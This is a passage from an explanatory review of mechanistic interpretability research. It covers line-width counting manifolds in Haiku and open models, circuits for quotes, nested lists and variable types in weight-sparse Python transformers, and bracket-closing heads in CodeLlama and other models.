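These tests are persuasive because the researchers predicted the error from the mechanism. But all 180 insertions used one prompt, and code symbols might also change which words Haiku expects next. Inserting the symbols while holding the counting heads' attention at its original values would separate the two explanations. If the distraction causes the error, the line break should become likely again.

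### Features and geometry as two descriptions

The ten features and the curve describe the same thing. One can state the count by listing which features fire and how strongly, or by giving a point on the curve. One can also describe a boundary head's action as a set of links between count features and width features, or as a single rotation. With ten features for each quantity, there are 100 possible links, but specifying the rotation takes little more than its offset.

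The researchers call the extra detail in the feature description a "complexity tax". The feature description can be a true account of the computation and still be more complicated than necessary. The geometric description is simpler, but finding it takes a lot of time, and it works best for a quantity that the researcher can already name and measure.

In practice, the researchers needed the features first. They had started with only probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they trained probes on a blend of token position and line width. They had also not expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They used the features to identify the right quantities, but could distinguish dozens of similar-looking features only on text with controlled widths.

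Crosscoders of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, so the larger ones did not keep dividing the curve into smaller pieces, although some theories of SAE scaling allow for such splitting. Some features did split by line width. Three features all fired from about 20 to 45 characters, one at every line width, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line. Features like these would co-activate because they cover the same stretch of the curve, whereas neighbouring features co-activate because their stretches overlap.

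### Other models and other quantities

Gradient clustering had already identified line-break prediction as a distinct skill in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the Haiku study on larger open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break in the right place and how well a linear probe could decode the count at the best layer.

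| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, because some collections contain more wrapped text than others. Encoding the count also isn't enough to predict the breaks. A probe could read the count slightly better in the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet that model predicted far fewer of the breaks.

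The stronger models represented the character count along a smooth curve, and public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had features whose activation rose and fell along it. One Llama feature was strongest near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. The Neuronpedia labels for these features often didn't describe this role. The signal was clearest in later layers than in Haiku, and never in the first two.

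This replication covers only the representation of the count. T-Tech did not intervene on the models or look for boundary heads. Because the test used only one line width, it also can't show whether the models compare the count with a width that varies. Part of the probe's success could come from the number of tokens since the last break, which rises with the number of characters.

Evidence on tables and code is more mixed. The Haiku study found curves with the same ringing for row and column numbers in large synthetic tables. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted how many components accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

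| Quantity | Probe score on held-out tokens | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1 to 4 |
| Indentation level | 94–95% correct | 2 to 3 in Gemma 2 |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4 to 5 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret a single component as a match for Haiku's curve. But averages that vary almost entirely along one component lie close to a straight line, whereas it takes six components to capture Haiku's count. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 is distinct. The single component may therefore show little more than whether any bracket is open.

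They suggest that representations are simplest when the token reveals the value. This doesn't fit table columns well, because the separator is the same character in every column. A model has to count separators unless the cell contents identify the column.

They also measured how much each attention head's query matrix rearranges the distances between the averages. Heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the indentation levels far more than heads in either Gemma model, while keeping the levels in order. This resembles part of what Haiku's boundary heads do. But the measure leaves out the keys, so it can't show that a head compares one quantity with another.

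In a final test, they replaced the three main directions at one token with those from a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma 2 2B, this cut the probe's accuracy from 92 to 18 per cent, while replacing random directions hardly changed it. They did not measure the effect on the next token, so it is unclear whether these models use the directions when they write a table.

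## Quotes, brackets and variable types in code

The line-breaking study had to search a large dictionary for the relevant features of an already trained model. Another option is to train a model that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models that predict Python code. Without a feature dictionary, they traced three skills through a handful of neurons and attention channels: closing a string, closing a nested list, and tracking a variable's type.

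### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few coordinates. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

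After each ordinary training update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100 per cent and usually fell to its final value over the first half of training. In most places in the model, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. Most of the models have eight layers and read up to 256 tokens. Versions of GPT-4 wrote the code the models were trained on, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

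The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In the quote task, for example, the two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening quote. The table shows five of the tasks.

| What the model has to track | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| Whether a single or double quote opened the string | `')` or `")` |
| Whether a list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
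| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether the text is inside a dictionary or a list | `:` or `,` |
| Whether the line says `while True` or `return True` | `:` or a line break |

For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do it. The nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to each coordinate of the residual stream, and the edges were the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node had a switch that, when off, fixed the node at its average activation over the training text. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, and took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent, while guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69.

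The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The factor of 16 comes from comparing circuits made of neurons and channels in both models, so it doesn't show that sparse training gives smaller circuits than a good feature dictionary for a dense model would. Gao and colleagues also rescaled each pruned model's final scores because its probabilities were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

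### Closing a string

The tokenizer treats `("` and `('` as single tokens, so the model receives the bracket and the quote together. The circuit for closing the string has two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron produces a positive signal for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the current token. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

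The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It is small enough to check one connection at a time, unlike the code and mathematics lobe in Gemma 2 2B, which contains thousands of features. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

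Both neurons respond to the opening quote, so a co-activation count would link them. A count of only positive activations would link them only on double quotes, because the second neuron is negative on single ones. Neither neuron affects the other, but they belong to one circuit because the attention head needs the first to find the quote and the second to identify its type.

The head's query is almost the same at every token. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant value on ordinary code, the loss rose by only 0.000026 per token. But if the query never changes, the head has no obvious way to distinguish an open string from a closed one, so earlier strings with the other kind of quote might bias the prediction toward the wrong quote mark. Prompts such as `print('a'); print("b` would test this.

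### Counting nested lists

A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The circuit for this task has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening square bracket writes a signal to the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token so far and averages that signal. The researchers call the result the list depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the list depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs its attention when no query and key match strongly enough. Only a high list depth overcomes the sink, and the head then promotes `]]`.

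The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its weakness is the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In the following example, each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
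| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.15 separates the two short lists correctly. But the long nested list scores only 0.05, less than the short flat list, so the model would close it with a single bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. As nested lists got longer, the list-depth signal weakened and the model began to choose `]`. They also predicted the opposite error. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list raises the average, and adding one made the model choose `]]`.

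Dense models of similar ability, which weren't trained to have few connections, also failed on long nested lists. This is some of the best evidence that the sparse circuit resembles what ordinary models do, but it isn't conclusive, because other methods of counting could also become less accurate as a list grows.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for building algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand, cites a 2020 result by Hahn that gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. If the position signals are bounded and the steps that act on each token can't magnify small differences without limit, changing one token in a text of n tokens alters any activation by at most a constant divided by n. A single extra bracket therefore has less effect as the text grows. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations at each token,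 can in principle avoid this limit by amplifying a small difference.

The simplified circuit also leaves out attention in layer 3, which strengthens the depth signal, and a late MLP layer, which helps turn the result into a prediction. Gao and colleagues strengthened the remaining signals to compensate. To test whether layer 3 was redundant at this point, they replaced its output with a multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the output. The replacement therefore preserves most, but not all, of what layer 3 contributes.

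The list-depth channel has one value outside any list, another inside a flat list and a third inside a nested list. Simply counting how often the channel fires would miss the difference between flat and nested lists, which the task depends on.

### Tracking a variable's type

Suppose a program contains `current = set()` and then, several lines later, `current` again. The next token is likely to be `.add`. If the first line was `current = ""`, it is more likely to be `+=`, which appends text to a string. The model connects the two lines with two attention heads:

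1. When the model reads `set()` or `""`, a head in layer 4 copies in the name `current` from just before it. That position now holds both the type and the name.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. It matches the copied name at the earlier position, and the head brings the type forward.

The pair works much like an induction head, except that the layer 6 head copies the variable's type instead of the token itself.

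Patching between paired prompts can miss part of this circuit. If both prompts use the name `current` and differ only in its type, the parts that carry the name have the same activations in both. Patching them changes nothing, even though the model can't find the type without them. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation partly for this reason. Researchers who prefer patching could add pairs in which the name changes and the type stays the same.

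This circuit is more complicated than the one for quotes. It uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues describe it as only partly interpretable. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits. They chose all three because they looked simple, so the other 17 tasks may well be harder to explain.

### Explaining one weight at a time

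A circuit explains what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do other things on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues, and from two dense models.

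For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those passages to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions of where the weight matters. One such function might return true whenever a quotation mark comes just before a word. To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f was true, and calculated

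recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

where L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where f was false, and called the result the inverse. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where f is true reduces the increase to 0.0002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase to 0.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. Here it is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function also failed if it was true on more than half of all tokens, because such a broad description is not very informative.

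The table shows how many weights passed on the text used to write the description, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

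The fairest comparison is between the story models, because they share an architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse model is about six times as interpretable. Pythia's fall from 12.0 to 0.4 per cent is a reason to be cautious about descriptions in general, because a language model that proposes 100 of them will often find one that fits the examples by chance.

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which is higher than the range from the strictest test. Even at 31 per cent, most nonzero weights are left without a short description. The method also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. It might find that a weight matters after an opening bracket without showing whether the weight helps to count brackets or to predict the first argument.

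### Closing brackets in ordinary models

In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) studied brackets in CodeLlama 7B, a dense model that Meta trained for programming and did not design to be readable. They gave it 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(1`, each with a comment describing what the line should do. CodeLlama's tokenizer has single tokens for `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so the model has to predict the right number of closing brackets in one step.

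CodeLlama was right on every prompt that needed two or four closing brackets, but on only 76 per cent of those that needed three. The difference comes from the prompts, since all the ones it failed had 9 to 11 opening brackets in the line, while those that needed four closing brackets had at most 8. The model seems to miscount when a line contains many brackets, some of them already closed.

To see when the answer emerges, Miller and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer directly into token scores. The right token typically reached first place at layer 25 of 32 when the line needed two closing brackets, but only in the last few layers when it needed three or four.

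Two attention heads stood out, 30.0 (layer 30, head 0) and 27.24, which both attend mainly to a function call that is still open. Head 30.0 promotes the correct number of closing brackets, but head 27.24 promotes two regardless of how many are correct, which helps when the answer is two and hurts otherwise. Their attention patterns alone would have suggested that they do the same job.

*Failure by Interference*, a follow-up by Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), looked for such conflicts in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All the models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when the line needed one or two closing brackets, but their accuracy varied widely when the line needed more.

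| Model | Three closing brackets | Four closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The researchers tested each attention head and MLP neuron separately by converting its output into token scores and checking whether the right closing token scored higher than the other three. They counted a component as sound if it was right at least 70 per cent of the time on two or more of the task's four versions. Few components qualified. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 passed on one version, six on two, and only head 30.0 on all four. That head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent.

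The same head in Llama 2 7B, from which Meta developed CodeLlama, passes on only two versions. Further training on code may have made an existing head more general.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because faulty parts outweigh sound ones. In a made-up example, one sound head adds 2 to the score of the right token, `)))`, and three faulty heads each add 1 to the score of the wrong token, `))`, which wins 3 to 2. Doubling only the sound head's output makes the right token win 4 to 3.

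Even among the better parts, most raise the scores of several closing tokens at once, and raise the right one only slightly more than the others. One CodeLlama neuron raises `)` when its activation is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. Its activation averaged −1.04 on lines that needed one bracket and 1.29 on lines that needed four, so its sign helps distinguish one bracket from four, but not three from four.

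Rai and colleagues based their repair on this diagnosis. They ranked the heads by how many versions of the task they handled and how accurately they promoted the right token, then multiplied the output of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three closing brackets from 0 to 100 per cent, and strengthening ten did almost the same for four. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model close to 100 per cent on every version, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets, an exception the researchers could not explain.

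To check for side effects, they strengthened 20 heads in each of the three largest models and ran HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Llama 2 7B solved nine more problems, raising its score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent. CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia one more, so the repair did little harm.

The measured repair is probably larger than it would be on real code. Every prompt used one template, a `print` call around nested `str` calls, and the test prompts differed from those used for ranking only in the number inside. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. The scoring also required the model to produce all the closing brackets as one token. A model that closed four brackets by writing `))` twice would count as wrong despite producing valid code, although the researchers report that models rarely closed the brackets correctly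 this way.

The study found that heads that matter in a circuit aren't always good ones to strengthen, which is useful to know when steering a feature group. The researchers raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four brackets to about 100 per cent by strengthening ten well-chosen heads. When they also strengthened five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4 per cent. Those five heads pass information to later parts of the model, which may not work properly when the signal is unusually strong. In Pythia, two separate sets of four heads could each raise accuracy to about 100 per cent, so the model has backups.

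### Whether models use nesting depth

When a text mixes several kinds of brackets, nesting depth can help a model find the most recent bracket that is still open. In `([]{`, the depth after each token is 1, 2, 1, 2. The latest opening bracket at the current depth of 2 is `{`, so the next closing bracket has to be `}`.

Yang and colleagues describe the parts needed to build this into a transformer. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens can average +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. After `([]{` this gives (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, the depth divided by the number of tokens. A later head can look up earlier positions with a matching value and choose the latest. Two layers are a natural minimum, since a one-layer transformer can't recognise languages of balanced brackets unless its size grows with the length of the text.

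A trained model may use a different method. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The training data contained only balanced brackets, with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10, 14 or 18. The models predicted the right closing bracket at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the matching bracket was ten or more tokens back.

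A linear probe on the last layer partly recovered the depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values in one model. Sharma and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from the residual stream. In the models trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy didn't change. Removing two directions that encoded the distance between brackets also made no difference, whereas removing two random directions cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

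Attention mattered far more. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head puts about 98 per cent of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random connection.

Probes can therefore read depth from these models, although the final prediction doesn't need it. The models may still use depth earlier, because the probes read the output of the last layer, and removing a direction there can't affect an attention step that has already run. When Sharma and colleagues removed the matching directions from the head's queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, so those directions may help the head find that bracket.

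That test also has a weakness, because it removed 8 to 32 directions from models with only 64 dimensions. Removing eight random directions from the residual stream had already cut accuracy by almost half. Removing random directions from the queries and keys as a comparison would show whether the probe's directions matter more than random ones.

The accuracy measure also matters because it covers pairs of matching brackets, where the model mainly has to get the type right. Depth would be more useful for predicting whether another bracket can open, since these languages have a maximum depth. A model might use depth for that prediction and ignore it when choosing between `)` and `}`.

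The researchers repeated the experiment on simple sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked it in both layers. One of the bracket models also matched brackets in the first layer. Models with the same design and training data can therefore learn different circuits, even for a simple task.

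Larger models need the same kind of test. Gemma 2 and Qwen3-4B may match brackets by using attention to find the opening bracket, without storing an accurate depth, so Bassi and Tomar's weak probe scores for bracket depth don't mean that these models can't match brackets.

### Whether small circuits describe large models

The sparse models are small, and their training forces them to use few connections. Without this constraint, a dense model might do the same task in a much messier way. CodeLlama's many competing heads suggest that this happens with brackets. Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and doubt that sparse training will ever produce a leading model.

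They propose to address this by training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one. The two models have the same number of layers, and a pair of maps called a bridge connects them before each attention and MLP step. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and switches to the other partway through. A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model.

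Gao and colleagues tried this with a pair of four-layer models on two tasks. In the first, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value and transferred the change to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that responds to lines beginning with words such as `if` and `while`, which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

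These results show that the dense model has a direction for quote type and uses it, but not that it computes the quote type with the same two neurons and one head. The bridge would work equally well if the dense model spread the calculation over hundreds of neurons and only the result matched. Comparing the intermediate steps would require intervening at several points in both models, including on parts that the sparse circuit leaves out.

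The failure on long lists is stronger evidence in one respect, because those dense models had no sparse model to match. The sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models initialized with different random weights. But similar training text can produce similar errors, and the bracket-only models reached similar accuracy with circuits in different layers.

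All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those in everyday use. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest building a series of sparse models, up to GPT-3's ability, to see whether the same circuits keep appearing. It would take less compute to bridge a large model on only one narrow kind of text. For syntax, that text could be code with nested brackets, where a researcher can calculate the right answer for every prompt.
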